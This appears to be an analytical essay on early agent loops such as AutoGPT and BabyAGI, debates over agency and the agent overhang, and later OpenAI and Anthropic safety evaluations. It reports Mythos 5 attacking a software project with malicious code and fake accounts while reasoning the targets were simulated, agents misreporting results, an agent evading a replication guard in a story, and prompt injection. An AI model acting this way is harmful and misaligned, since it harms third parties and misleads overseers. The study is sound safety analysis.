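The original BabyAGI is weaker evidence against the claim. It had no commands, so its outputs affected only its own records and task list. When it reported that an outreach programme for underserved communities was finished, its next step could respond only to its own text, not to the actual state of those communities.

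Kenton and colleagues also show how someone can miss an agent by examining its parts separately. In an actor-critic system, one part (the critic) only predicts the reward for each action, and the other (the actor) only picks the action the critic rates most highly. An analyst who treated the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence the reward. A simpler diagram that treats the actor and critic as one agent gives the right answer. Similarly, in AutoGPT, GPT-4 only writes text and the scaffold only follows its code, but together they can steer towards a saved weather report.

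A weakness of this account is that its result can depend on how the analyst builds the causal model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that the algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example only when the model includes extra variables for the rules behind each event. The models with and without these variables describe essentially the same situation. The paper offers a continuous measure of goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no answer.

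AutoGPT's agency is better described as a matter of degree. MacDermott and colleagues list several dimensions of agency, including how many options a system has, how much influence it has and how well it adapts. AutoGPT had many options, and users could give it almost any goal, but it did badly on coherence, which is how consistently a system's decisions serve the same goal. Their post uses AutoGPT as an example of an agent that quickly veers off course.

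### Agency and the observer's choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, a set of choices the observer makes beforehand. In their account, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. AutoGPT can meet or fail each of these four conditions, depending on the observer's choices.

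The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of them or part of their surroundings. The boundary around AutoGPT is unclear in the same way, since its saved files can be part of the program's memory or part of the world it acts on.

The source of an action is just as uncertain. To save a report, GPT-4 writes the name of a command, the user types "y" to approve it, and the scaffold writes the file. An analyst who counts the user's approval may see a person using a program, but without that step the program appears to act by itself.

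Observers can easily attribute goals to simple objects. They can describe a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C as wanting the room at 20°C, or a rock as wanting to roll downhill. They therefore need a standard for which goals are meaningful. AutoGPT meets a fairly demanding standard, because changing the user's goal changes what the program does in a broadly predictable way. Adaptation raises the same difficulty as Kenton's test, because an observer can treat a new response to an error as a change in behaviour or as the output of one fixed rule.

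Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument without a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame. Some frames are clearly more useful than others for a given purpose. If every frame were equally good, calling something a tool or an agent would tell people very little. The speed of a train also depends on the frame of reference, but a person standing on the track should measure it relative to the track.

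For safety, it is useful to treat everything between the user's goal and its effects on the world as one system. Viewed this way, AutoGPT was a weak agent. The user supplied its goal, the loop kept it going, and GPT-4 provided most of its skill. BabyAGI had the same basic arrangement but much less influence on the world until other developers added commands it could run.

### Sarah Constantin's objection

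In April 2023 the blogger Sarah Constantin argued in *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* that programs like AutoGPT were not agents in the dangerous sense. She agreed that a sufficiently powerful, goal-driven AI would threaten human survival, that people could build one in principle, and that stopping it would probably be impossible. But she did not expect one in the 2020s and thought one unlikely in the 2030s, because existing models lacked causal understanding and stable goals.

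Constantin's argument about causes starts from the idea that an agent has to predict what its actions would cause, including actions it has never taken, and that knowing which events tend to occur together is not enough. In *Sarah Constantin: Why I Am Not an AI Doomer*, a discussion of her post on LessWrong, one reader gave the example of trees swaying in the wind. People know that the wind moves the trees and not the other way round, but this is surprisingly hard to establish just by watching.

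She argued that an agent must be able to keep the same goal when its way of describing the world changes. She compared existing models to a chess program trained on one notation for positions, which generally could not use its knowledge with another. A person who wants to be richer can recognize money as cash, a bank balance or shares. AutoGPT could copy the words "increase net worth" into every prompt, but this did not guarantee that the model would keep track of what they referred to.

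The programs' failures support her view. BabyAGI treated a description of an outreach programme as the programme itself, and AutoGPT reported feedback from users who did not exist. The goal stayed in the prompt, but the programs stopped distinguishing between achieving it and writing that they had. The philosopher Nicholas Shea makes a related point in *Representation and Agency*, arguing that accounts which explain agency through a system's real internal representations should require some unity of purpose. AutoGPT would have struggled to meet that requirement.

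In the essay where he discussed AutoGPT's accomplishments, Mowshowitz also replied to Constantin, conceding that AutoGPT lacked robust goals and that this might be a fatal weakness. But he thought better scaffolds could make an AI's goals about as stable as a person's, though building them would take many people years, whereas a simple loop took days. He also argued that a good model of the world has to include causes, so causal understanding should arrive as AI models improve, even if nobody sets out to add it.

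He was most confident in rejecting her view that companies had little financial reason to solve these problems. He argued that a real agent would be extremely valuable, so people would keep trying to build one even if it was dangerous.

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether joining parts together would count as a solution. One suggested connecting the chess program to a vision network so that it could play from pictures of the board. Another objected that the connecting code would just translate the pictures, and the chess program itself would not have learned to read them. Both were right, because the combined system could play from pictures even though the chess program alone could not. To someone who wants a good move from a photograph, it doesn't matter which part reads it. Another reader pointed out that individual neurons have no goals concerning the outside world either.

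Constantin later wrote in *Rethinking AI* that she no longer stood by the 2023 post as written and expected the industry to create fully intelligent minds sooner or later. She said she had underestimated how much money would go into difficult approaches such as AI-trained robots, which is close to Mowshowitz's point about incentives. She still thought there was something special about goal-seeking that she did not fully understand, and that the models of the time did not have it.

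Her original argument explains well why AutoGPT was not a threat to humanity, but it is less convincing as a reason to call the program a tool. An agent with a poor grasp of causes and an unstable goal can still delete the wrong files or book a table without asking. Her standard helps judge whether an agent could carry out a long plan against opposition, but most users and bystanders would have reason to worry well before an agent could do that.

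One reader of Mowshowitz's essay preferred to call AutoGPT a tool, comparing it to a spreadsheet with planning added. They thought its agent-like behaviour came from planning procedures that people had specified, and that the program had no clear separation between its beliefs and its values. Another reader replied that the practical question was whether knowing AutoGPT's goal helped to predict its behaviour, and thought that it did. The disagreement was mostly about the label, since the reader who preferred "tool" still expected such programs, as people gave them more complex tasks, to cause the harms Mowshowitz described.

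### Choosing a boundary to suit a conclusion

The answer depends on whether the claim is about the model alone or the whole product, so people can choose whichever gives the answer they want. A company that sells a model has an incentive to describe the model alone when asked about its dangers, and the whole product when advertising what it can do. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the company misleads readers if it answers a question about the product by describing only the model.

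Altman's description of language models as prediction machines may be an example, but it is not strong evidence of a deliberate tactic. He was explaining why ChatGPT makes factual errors, and he mentioned browsing in a footnote. Still, a senator who took his description to cover everything people could build on GPT-4 would have been wrong.

Critics can make the opposite mistake by treating goals supplied by the user, such as ChaosGPT's, as the model's own. They may also mistake threatening language for ability. ChaosGPT sounded as if it could destroy the world, but it had effectively no chance of doing so. A contributor to *“GPT agents” are cool experiments, but the demos look sort of fake?*, another LessWrong discussion, compared the reaction with a story about an 1895 film audience that fled from a moving picture of a train.

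Researchers can also choose the wrong boundary by accident. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, re-examined a proposal for a recommender system, a program that suggests videos or articles. The worry was that it might push people towards extreme views because their clicks would then be easier to predict. The proposal was to reward the program for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The researchers who proposed this, including *Discovering Agents* co-author Tom Everitt, had concluded that the program would have no incentive to change anyone's views.

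The conclusion depended on where the model of the user came from, which the original diagram did not show. Developers usually build such models from records of past clicks. Those records reflect how people's opinions changed after they saw earlier recommendations, so the program's choices would still depend on how it influenced people. The proposal looked less safe once the boundary included data collection.

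Readers can catch many of these mistakes by checking whether a safety claim describes the system people actually use, and who can change the parts of that system. In March 2023, claims about a chatbot that waited for messages fit the ChatGPT website, because OpenAI supplied the model, the hidden instructions and the page, but they did not fit the API, where any customer could add a loop.

AutoGPT's developers would have had the same problem if they had claimed that the program always asks before acting, because any user could turn off that default with one option. The owner of a web page could also change part of the prompt by planting text on the page. A claim that an agent follows its user's instructions therefore has to cover how it handles instructions from other people.

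No company can test every scaffold that someone might build, but it can state which ones it tested and avoid drawing conclusions about the rest. It can also rely more on limits that hold whatever the model does. For example, if the operating system does not let a program delete a file, changing the prompt will not give it permission. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues more broadly that researchers need to study whole systems to understand what agentic AI can do.

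### Safe answers and unsafe actions in 2026

A test from July 2026 shows that the problem did not go away as models improved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. AISI (2026) reported that in the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

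In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulations. They found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. In its reasoning, it often concluded that the targets were simulated and supported this with invalid arguments. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers recommended that, even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation, evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, meaning that the model does not reliably act as intended.

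A tester who had only asked Mythos 5 about the ethics of the attack would often have received a reassuring answer. That answer would have shown how the model responds to the question, but it would have been poor evidence of how the model acts during a long task. Part of the difference may be that a direct question draws attention to the harm, while during a task the model also has an objective to complete and many steps in which to reason its way around the objection.

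The boundary test also limits what people can conclude from the incident. AISI deliberately ran its evaluations with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, whereas Anthropic uses cyber safeguards on its general-release models. The nine runs out of 43 are therefore better evidence about the model without those safeguards, and are not an estimate of how often Anthropic's ordinary products would attack someone.

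## Did building weak agents early help or harm safety?

Building weak agents early probably made little difference to safety. The agents of 2023 did no known serious harm, and they let people watch agent loops fail when the stakes were low. But they did little to prevent a later jump in what agents could do, and there is not much evidence that they alarmed anyone into behaving differently. Commentators at the time expected larger effects and disagreed about whether they would be good.

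### The agent overhang

An agent overhang is a gap between what models could do as agents and what existing agents can do. In *On AutoGPT*, Mowshowitz argued that such a gap would be dangerous and that AutoGPT's early arrival was therefore good news. He thought Plan A, keeping AI systems from becoming agents at all, had already failed. His Plan B was to have people build agents while the models were still weak.

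If developers build agents from the start, each generation is only somewhat stronger than the last. Mowshowitz hoped that failures along the way would serve as "fire alarms" and give people time to correct their mistakes. If nobody had written an agent loop until a far more capable model came out, and someone had then written one in a few days, people would have gone from no agents to very powerful ones with no experience of how they fail.

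He wanted researchers to test agents at every stage. He suggested, for example, putting an agent in an online game, telling it to collect as much gold as possible, and seeing whether it took over the game's economy. He noted that an agent able to manipulate other players might also act outside the game, so the test would become unsafe with a strong enough model. He also asked readers to say in advance what would worry them, such as an agent that could earn money legally without a low cap on its earnings. One reader answered that an agent that made money by spotting price differences would be only slightly alarming, but one that planted a false news story to move the markets would be very alarming.

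Plan A still had supporters. The forum post *Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI* argues that humans should supply the volition, and that AI can probably transform the world without being an agent. That may be true, but Mowshowitz mainly doubted whether people would refrain from building agents.

A reader on LessWrong thought his reasoning was circular, because the evidence that people would not hold back was AutoGPT itself. Without it, he could have said that Plan A was working. The reader added that hardly anyone had asked developers to hold back, and that safety researchers had objected only feebly, without calling for a ban on agents or the withdrawal of ChatGPT plugins.

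This is a good objection to using the argument as an excuse for AutoGPT, since Richards could not justify releasing the program by pointing out that someone had released it. The prediction had better support, because Richards and Nakajima had the same idea independently within weeks of each other, and several similar projects came before GPT-4. Someone would almost certainly have published an agent loop in 2023 without either of them.

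It does not follow that every later improvement was inevitable too.

### Christiano's estimate

In July 2023, Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, put rough numbers on the overhang argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023). He wrote that companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agent design mattered, a small later investment in the neglected improvements, which he compared to dry tinder, could produce a large jump.

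He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day of extra time would be worth at least twice as much later, when AI systems were more dangerous and more people were working on the risks. Counting in 2023 days, and using exactly twice, the sum is:

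```
net value = -1 + (days regained later × 2)

0   days regained:  -1 + 0   = -1
0.5 days regained:  -1 + 1   =  0
0.9 days regained:  -1 + 1.8 = +0.8
```

Christiano considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable, so his central guess was roughly break-even. He called himself ambivalent and strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents to improve safety.

His main recommendation, which was narrower, was that evaluators should publish what agents could and could not do, even if this helped the people building them. Companies and governments that underestimate a system will take too few precautions. The people building agents already know a good deal about what agents can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of publishing were five to ten times the harms.

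In the discussion of *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, one reader said that if someone was about to build ChaosGPT anyway, it was useful for evaluators to try something similar first under controlled conditions. The same reader thought that building a better ChaosGPT than users would have attempted was probably a bad idea. Another reader pointed out that developers who practised on weak models would also get more out of strong ones.

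Later results suggest that the overhang was real but fairly small. Better scaffolds raised GPT-4's scores on the GAIA questions, but newer models scored much higher still. Much of the newer models' improvement probably came from training, and hobbyists could not have achieved that part early by writing scaffolds in 2023.

Scaffolds also improve quickly once people have a reason to work on them. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* points out that agents are ordinary software, so developers can change them a little at a time. New models come out months apart, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes has several releases in one day. This speed makes a sudden jump more plausible when a strong model arrives, but it also means a head start of a year or two on scaffolds gives little advantage.

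### Goals and reasoning in plain English

Others argued that agents like AutoGPT might be safer than the alternatives. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), published that April, the alignment researcher Seth Herd wrote that agents this easy to build were terrible news because they would speed up AI progress, and that ChaosGPT gave him his first visceral fear of being killed by AI. But he saw one large advantage, which was that a person can read what these agents are planning, because they take their goals from users in English and also reason in English.

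Herd did not think this solved the problem of making AI do what people want. Someone still has to choose a good goal. He was appalled by a proposal to give agents the top-level goal of reducing suffering. A reader of *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* observed that an agent could achieve that by painlessly reducing the human population to zero. An agent might also misread its goal or lose track of it while working on subtasks.

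The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a more detailed case in 2023 by comparing language agents, which include AutoGPT and BabyAGI, with systems that learn from numerical rewards. In one experiment with such a system, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for raising the bottom of the red brick. It learned to flip the brick over instead. In another, a program trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys even when it had more than it needed.

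A user can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one. GPT-4 can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it, and can infer that spare keys are useless without chests to open. The agent also stores its beliefs, goals and plans as sentences, so a person or another program can check them for signs of trouble.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then applied this to an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had multiplied a series of probabilities to get the risk that humanity loses control of an artificial general intelligence. Each row in the table assumes that someone has built such an AI and that the rows above it are true.

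| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Smaller reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a safe system is much harder than building an unsafe one | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Total risk | About 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

Both revised totals translate the same verbal judgements into numbers, yet they differ by a factor of almost 40, so they are better read as illustrations than as estimates. They also leave out catastrophes that people cause on purpose. An agent that accepts goals in plain English is easier to use well, but someone can just as easily tell it to destroy humanity.

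One worry is that the model inside the agent might have its own goals and slip them into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that the model could not know its answers were controlling an agent, and that any plan it saved to memory would be readable. The first claim was already false of AutoGPT, whose prompt made clear that the model was choosing an agent's commands.

A commenter also predicted that companies would train separate models for agent work. Kirk-Giannini answered that a model trained to act as an agent and then run by itself would not be a language agent in their sense. This answer defends the argument but limits it to a design that companies might not choose.

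Christiano had a similar disagreement with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Christiano believed language model agents were an unusually safe route to powerful AI. At each step, AutoGPT did what a person would probably approve of, given the goal. Breaking work into readable steps might also let developers reach a given level of ability with a smaller model, which would be less likely to deceive them.

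Habryka doubted that agents would stay like this. He said AutoGPT did not work, and that he knew of hardly any task where handing parts of a problem to separate processes beat a well-written prompt. When another reader suggested Voyager, an agent that plays *Minecraft*, he accepted it as a good example. He expected companies to train agents on whole tasks and reward them for results, which would move the planning inside the model, where nobody could read it. Christiano expected the gains from written reasoning to keep growing, and offered to bet on it.

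Both were partly right. Leading models now reason at length in text before they act, as Christiano expected, but companies trained them to do this largely through reinforcement learning, as Habryka expected. The written reasoning is still useful. When investigators recreated the 2026 incident, they could read Mythos 5's bad arguments for attacking, although the written reasoning had not prevented the original attacks.

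Storing an agent's goals and memories as text also leaves them open to prompt injection. A stranger could change them by putting instructions on a website the agent reads, which would not change the model's weights.

### Open release and removable safeguards

Richards had also published AutoGPT for anyone to copy and change. The LessWrong post *Auto-GPT open sourced disaster* raised the concern that someone could build something very dangerous this way, by accident or on purpose.

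A commenter replied that AutoGPT might be a comparatively safe way for a first disaster to happen. The disaster might frighten governments into acting but not kill everyone. Every step required a call to OpenAI, so the company could stop a runaway agent by cutting off its access. No company could do this to an agent running on an open model, which anyone can download.

The investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn in April 2023 that people might eventually build agents on free models as capable as GPT-4. In 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a laboratory demonstration of an AI worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The worm used an open model running on a single graphics chip, so no company could have monitored its requests or cut it off.

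Refusals are also easier to remove from an open model. Latent Space reported that Yudkowsky had noted with approval that BabyAGI refused to turn the world into paperclips, a standard example of a disastrous goal for an AI. The refusal must have come from OpenAI's training, since Nakajima's code had no rule about which goals to accept. Someone who has downloaded a model can remove much of this behaviour with cheap further training. The same loop can therefore lose both the refusals and the stop button when its user switches to an open model.

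This objection applies more to open models than to AutoGPT. The loop was about the easiest part of such an agent to reproduce, so keeping Richards's code private would have delayed a determined person by a few days at most. It might have discouraged casual users, who were much more numerous but much less dangerous.

### The view that it was mostly hype

Some people thought both the hopes and the fears were exaggerated. Jim Fan, an AI scientist at Nvidia, called AutoGPT a fun experiment and "nothing more", according to VentureBeat's *As AI agents like Auto-GPT speed up generative AI race*. He warned that most of the impressive demonstrations were heavily cherry-picked. Others blamed "hustle bros" who hoped to get rich from the excitement.

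Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* was more sympathetic but also called reliable agents in open settings an unsolved research problem. Its example was an agent that tries to open a tweet, gets an error because it is not logged in, and does not work out that logging in might help.

The sceptics were right about the programs of 2023, which failed at most things people asked of them. This is a better objection to Herd's expectation of rapid progress than to Mowshowitz, who also called AutoGPT overhyped and whose argument depended on the first agents being weak. Many people tried the programs despite the poor results. AgentGPT, a version that ran in a web browser, had more than 280,000 users nine days after its launch on 8 April.

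### Mowshowitz's forecasts

In the same essay, Mowshowitz listed many predictions about agents. He apologized for giving few dates, explaining that he could not tell whether to think in weeks, months or years. The table covers seven predictions that can be checked.

| Forecast from April 2023 | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| In the short term, agents would be very limited and overhyped, with no string of major incidents or achievements | AutoGPT answered 22 of 466 GAIA questions, and ChaosGPT produced tweets | Right |
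| The most successful agents would at first be narrower and less autonomous | Coding agents became useful well before general personal agents | Right |
| Important economic effects would begin with models like GPT-4.5, or in about a year if those took a long time | In October 2025, the best agent still did only 2.5% of test freelance projects to a professional standard | Too early |
| Prompt injection would be a major problem, and people who let agents read their email would probably regret it | It is a leading security concern, but the best models now resist most attacks | Mostly right |
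| By the end of 2023, agents would be loose on the internet with no way to shut them down | There is no known case | Wrong |
| GPT-5-level models would make agents much more robust and much scarier | By November 2026, the best agent did 41.3% of the freelance projects to a professional standard | Right |
| People would give agents more and more authority | Many users of OpenClaw let it use their email, calendar and files | Right |

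General agents came back. In early 2026, Willison wrote that "Claw" was becoming the name for a category of personal agents like OpenClaw. Mowshowitz had said only that narrower agents would win "for a while", which turned out to be nearly three years.

His forecast about better models is the clearest success. As Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop*, Karpathy's autonomous agents ran 700 experiments in two days. AutoGPT could also run that long, but it would probably have spent most of the time repeating itself. The forecast that agents would become scarier is harder to measure, but the attacks by Mythos 5 are reasonable evidence for it.

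The warning about prompt injection was right, and it came when most people were worrying about agents running up bills or getting stuck in loops. Developers have since treated prompt injection as a basic design problem. Willison quotes a set of security principles under which an agent must reliably tell its user's instructions from all other text, and must ask before doing anything critical or irreversible. Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will reliably tell them apart. But the failed attacks on Irarrázaval's assistant suggest that "a high probability of regretting it" was too strong, at least for the best current models.

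The forecast about uncontrolled agents failed because the agents of 2023 were too weak and too dependent on OpenAI. ChaosGPT came closest in spirit, but its user could stop it by pressing two keys. The 2026 worm, although a laboratory demonstration, shows that the idea of uncontrolled agents was not absurd.

Mowshowitz predicted the direction of change better than its timing, and in both of his clear misses he expected change too early. The scoring slightly favors him, because a forecast without a date can still come true late and can hardly ever be shown to be wrong.

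### Herd's reassessment

Herd had predicted an internet full of AI agents "within a year". A reader later asked whether this had happened and answered "not obviously". In a follow-up that mentions models from late 2024, Herd wrote in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* that he was not sure agents had changed the landscape and progress had been a bit slower than he expected.

He gave two main reasons. Step-by-step reasoning had worked less well than he expected until companies trained models specifically for it, because people seldom write down all the steps of their thinking. Agents had also struggled to read web pages from the pages' code, so they needed models that could process the pages as images. Both problems were in the models, which is further evidence that better loops alone would not have improved agents much.

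Herd still expected agents built on language models to be the first AI systems that were both transformative and dangerous. But he now thought their biggest advantage was that companies train language models to follow instructions as intended, and he put less weight on being able to read their reasoning. He also wrote that too few people were working on safety problems specific to agents.

### Warnings and responses

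Early warnings help only if people know how to respond to them. Participants in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, wrote a short story about this, in which open-source developers build an agent that can improve its own code. They add a routine to stop it from running copies of itself, but the agent treats the routine as a bug and gets around it. Its copies spread to other servers, and the developers publish code for detecting them. This removes the copies that are easy to find, so the ones that hide best survive and multiply.

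The writers presented the story as an example, not a prediction. They acknowledged that the story would be implausible if early agents mostly disappointed their users and the excitement faded, which is close to what happened to AutoGPT. But the story is still a fair objection to Plan B, because its developers get their fire alarm while the agent is still fairly weak, and it does not save them.

Mowshowitz had little faith in the alarms either. He predicted that when evaluators found abilities that everyone had once considered too dangerous to release, companies would add some safeguards, change their standards and release the model anyway. If he was right, gradual progress would lead to more warnings but not necessarily to better decisions.

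AutoGPT affected what some people thought. It frightened Herd, and a commenter on Christiano's post said that such agents had surprised many people concerned about AI safety. Etzioni told Kahn that their development merited "careful assessment", and Marcus used AutoGPT as a warning in the Senate.

People who acted differently because of it are harder to find. Evaluators, for example, were already testing models as agents. Beth Barnes's team at the Alignment Research Center had run GPT-4 in a loop before Richards released AutoGPT. Barnes described the team's method in the talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*.

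It was also unclear what developers should do if an evaluation found sufficiently dangerous abilities, according to *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which discusses the team's later report on agents. The paper proposed that all the leading developers should then pause certain work until they had adequate precautions. The funder Open Philanthropy reported that 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but it judged that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role expected of them. These efforts addressed some of the dangers that AutoGPT had made visible, but nothing connects them to AutoGPT in particular.

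The clearest case of a warning changing someone's conduct was on a much smaller scale. Positive Security showed Richards's team how a web page could take over AutoGPT, and the team fixed the parts of the problem that ordinary software changes could fix.

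## What did developers, OpenAI and evaluators change afterwards?

Both developers gave up their original loops. Richards's company turned AutoGPT into a platform where users lay out the steps themselves, and Nakajima archived BabyAGI and started again. OpenAI, whose models both programs had used, began selling agents. Its safety reports also became more specific about the commands and scaffolds used to produce each result. AutoGPT probably had little influence on OpenAI's changes, because the company had announced ChatGPT plugins a week before Richards launched his program and was already moving towards models that take actions.

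### AutoGPT and BabyAGI after 2023

Richards's company, Significant Gravitas, raised $12 million in venture funding in October 2023, which it said it would use to develop AutoGPT further. In 2024 it relabelled the original program "classic" and built a platform for automating workflows with little programming. Users connect blocks on a screen, and each block performs one action, such as reading a web page or sending an email.

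The original AutoGPT let the model choose each command and when to stop. In a workflow, the user decides beforehand which block follows which. For a daily weather report, one block could fetch the forecast, a second could have a model summarize it, and a third could email the summary. The model may still write a bad summary, but it can't restart the task or delete a file, because the workflow has no block for either. The company probably wanted to make the system more reliable, since the open-ended loop had failed so often. Workflows are less flexible, though, since one built for weather reports can't also book a restaurant.

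Nakajima spent much of 2023 publishing variants of BabyAGI, named in alphabetical order from BabyBeeAGI to BabyFoxAGI. BabyCatAGI wrote its task list once, at the start, instead of rewriting it in every cycle. This removed the likely cause of the restarts Piltch had seen when he asked BabyAGI for Windows tutorials.

In September 2024 Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI and gave its name to a different program. He wrote in the new README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, that trying to expand BabyAGI had convinced him the best way to make a general agent was to "build the simplest thing that can build itself".

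The new program keeps a database of functions and uses a model to write more. In one of Nakajima's examples, a user asks it to get the day's score from the sports site ESPN and email it to someone. The program checks whether its existing functions can do this. If not, it divides the job into small parts, writes a function for each and saves them for reuse. In another mode, the user describes a kind of person, such as a salesperson at a software company, and the program generates tasks that this person might want done and writes functions for them.

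Nakajima added a warning that the framework was "not meant for production use" and that its self-building features might not work as intended. He was developing it alone, on nights and weekends.

AutoGPT's users had taken over decisions that the model used to make, but the new BabyAGI let the model decide which commands the program had. Any safety claim that listed those commands would be out of date as soon as the program wrote a new one.

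### OpenAI's own agents

In June 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its API. A developer could describe functions in a request, and the model would return the name of one and its arguments in JSON. Before this, AutoGPT had to ask for that format in its prompt and repair malformed replies. OpenAI was now training models to do what AutoGPT had improvised, so the company could no longer regard an agent loop as an unexpected use of a chat model.

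That December, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. The paper treated agency as a matter of degree, depending on how well a system can adapt and achieve complex goals with little supervision. It divided responsibility between the developer of the model, the deployer who builds and operates a system around it, and the user. Richards only partly fits the description of a deployer, because he built a system but left other people to operate it. The paper proposed practices such as limiting what an agent can do, requiring approval for some actions, and making sure that someone can always shut the agent down.

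By July 2025 OpenAI was selling its own general agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a product that can research a question over many steps, operate a web browser, run code, and read the user's files on services such as Google Drive.

AutoGPT had asked the user to approve every command unless they turned this off. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask only before actions with outside effects, such as buying something or sending an email. In tests, it asked before all financial transactions and before 91% of all the actions that called for confirmation. OpenAI considered the 91% figure an underestimate. The agent also paused if the user stopped watching while it was using a sensitive site, such as their bank's.

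OpenAI restricted what the agent's code could fetch from the internet and switched off ChatGPT's memory to limit what a hostile web page could steal. These restrictions are more reliable than the confirmations because they do not depend on how the model behaves. But OpenAI applied both "at launch" and wrote that it might revisit them, so anyone making a claim that relies on them would have to say that it does.

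Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can proactively browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

Not much of the tool description applies to these products. Altman said in 2023 that ChatGPT waits for someone to give it an input, which is not true of an agent that can act without a new message. His statement that people have a great deal of control is more accurate, because the user decides which accounts to connect and can refuse a purchase. But the user controls only permissions and a few important actions, and leaves the other steps to the agent. The model still does nothing between calls, but a subscriber learns almost nothing about the product from that fact.

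### More specific safety claims

In March 2023, OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources. In the *GPT-4o System Card* of August 2024, it reported that GPT-4o, "provided relevant tooling", completed none of the full tasks of this kind in 100 trials, although it managed some of the steps. One task was to set up an open-source language model on a rented cloud account. For a separate software engineering test, OpenAI reported using the best public scaffolds available at the time.

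This is a clear improvement, because a reader can work out how much the result supports. If the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 would be:

```
true success rate 3%:   0.97^100 = 0.05
true success rate 1%:   0.99^100 = 0.37
```

The result makes a success rate above 3% unlikely, but it is consistent with a rate of 1%. At that rate, someone who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The result applies only to GPT-4o with the commands and scaffold used in the test.

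OpenAI acknowledged this limit in the ChatGPT agent card. It called its evaluations a "lower bound" on what the model might do, since further training, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out abilities that neither OpenAI nor its outside testers had seen. A lower bound is hard to use as reassurance, because a safety claim has to put an upper limit on what the system can do.

OpenAI partly allowed for this by treating ChatGPT agent, as a precaution, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model at that level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks.

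The hacking tests in the card show how much a result can depend on the help testers give. In one test, the model had to break into a simulated online retailer's network and steal sensitive data. ChatGPT agent failed when testers gave it only the goal and a login key, and failed again with a rough plan. It succeeded reliably when they gave it part of the attack code.

ChatGPT agent apparently changed while SecureBio, an outside testing group, was evaluating its knowledge of biology. It had been carrying out long chains of searches, reasoning and code, but then began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. On ten other questions, which relied on searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. A score quoted without a description of how the product was working that day could therefore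 have misled people in either direction.

OpenAI also separated some claims about the model from claims about the product, more clearly than it had for GPT-4. In tests with text-based web pages, the agent ignored planted instructions 99.5% of the time. In the visual browser, it resisted attacks that required it to fetch private data only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for an earlier agent. OpenAI noted that these figures measured the model's behaviour without the monitors and other safeguards around it.

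The card describes a failure that AutoGPT's users would have recognized. When ChatGPT agent could not install a protein-design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's real results.

By May 2026 OpenAI had made the lower-bound principle part of its general policy. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it commits to treating any one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because scaffolds and testing methods keep improving. Some of the framework's danger thresholds also describe a model together with the commands it can run. For hacking, a model can reach the highest tier if, with such commands, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

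OpenAI changed its procedures again after July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. It described the changes that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards now have to pass one safety review before employees use the model and another before its public release. Before internal use, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had urged the company in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to assess such risks before broad internal use rather than after.

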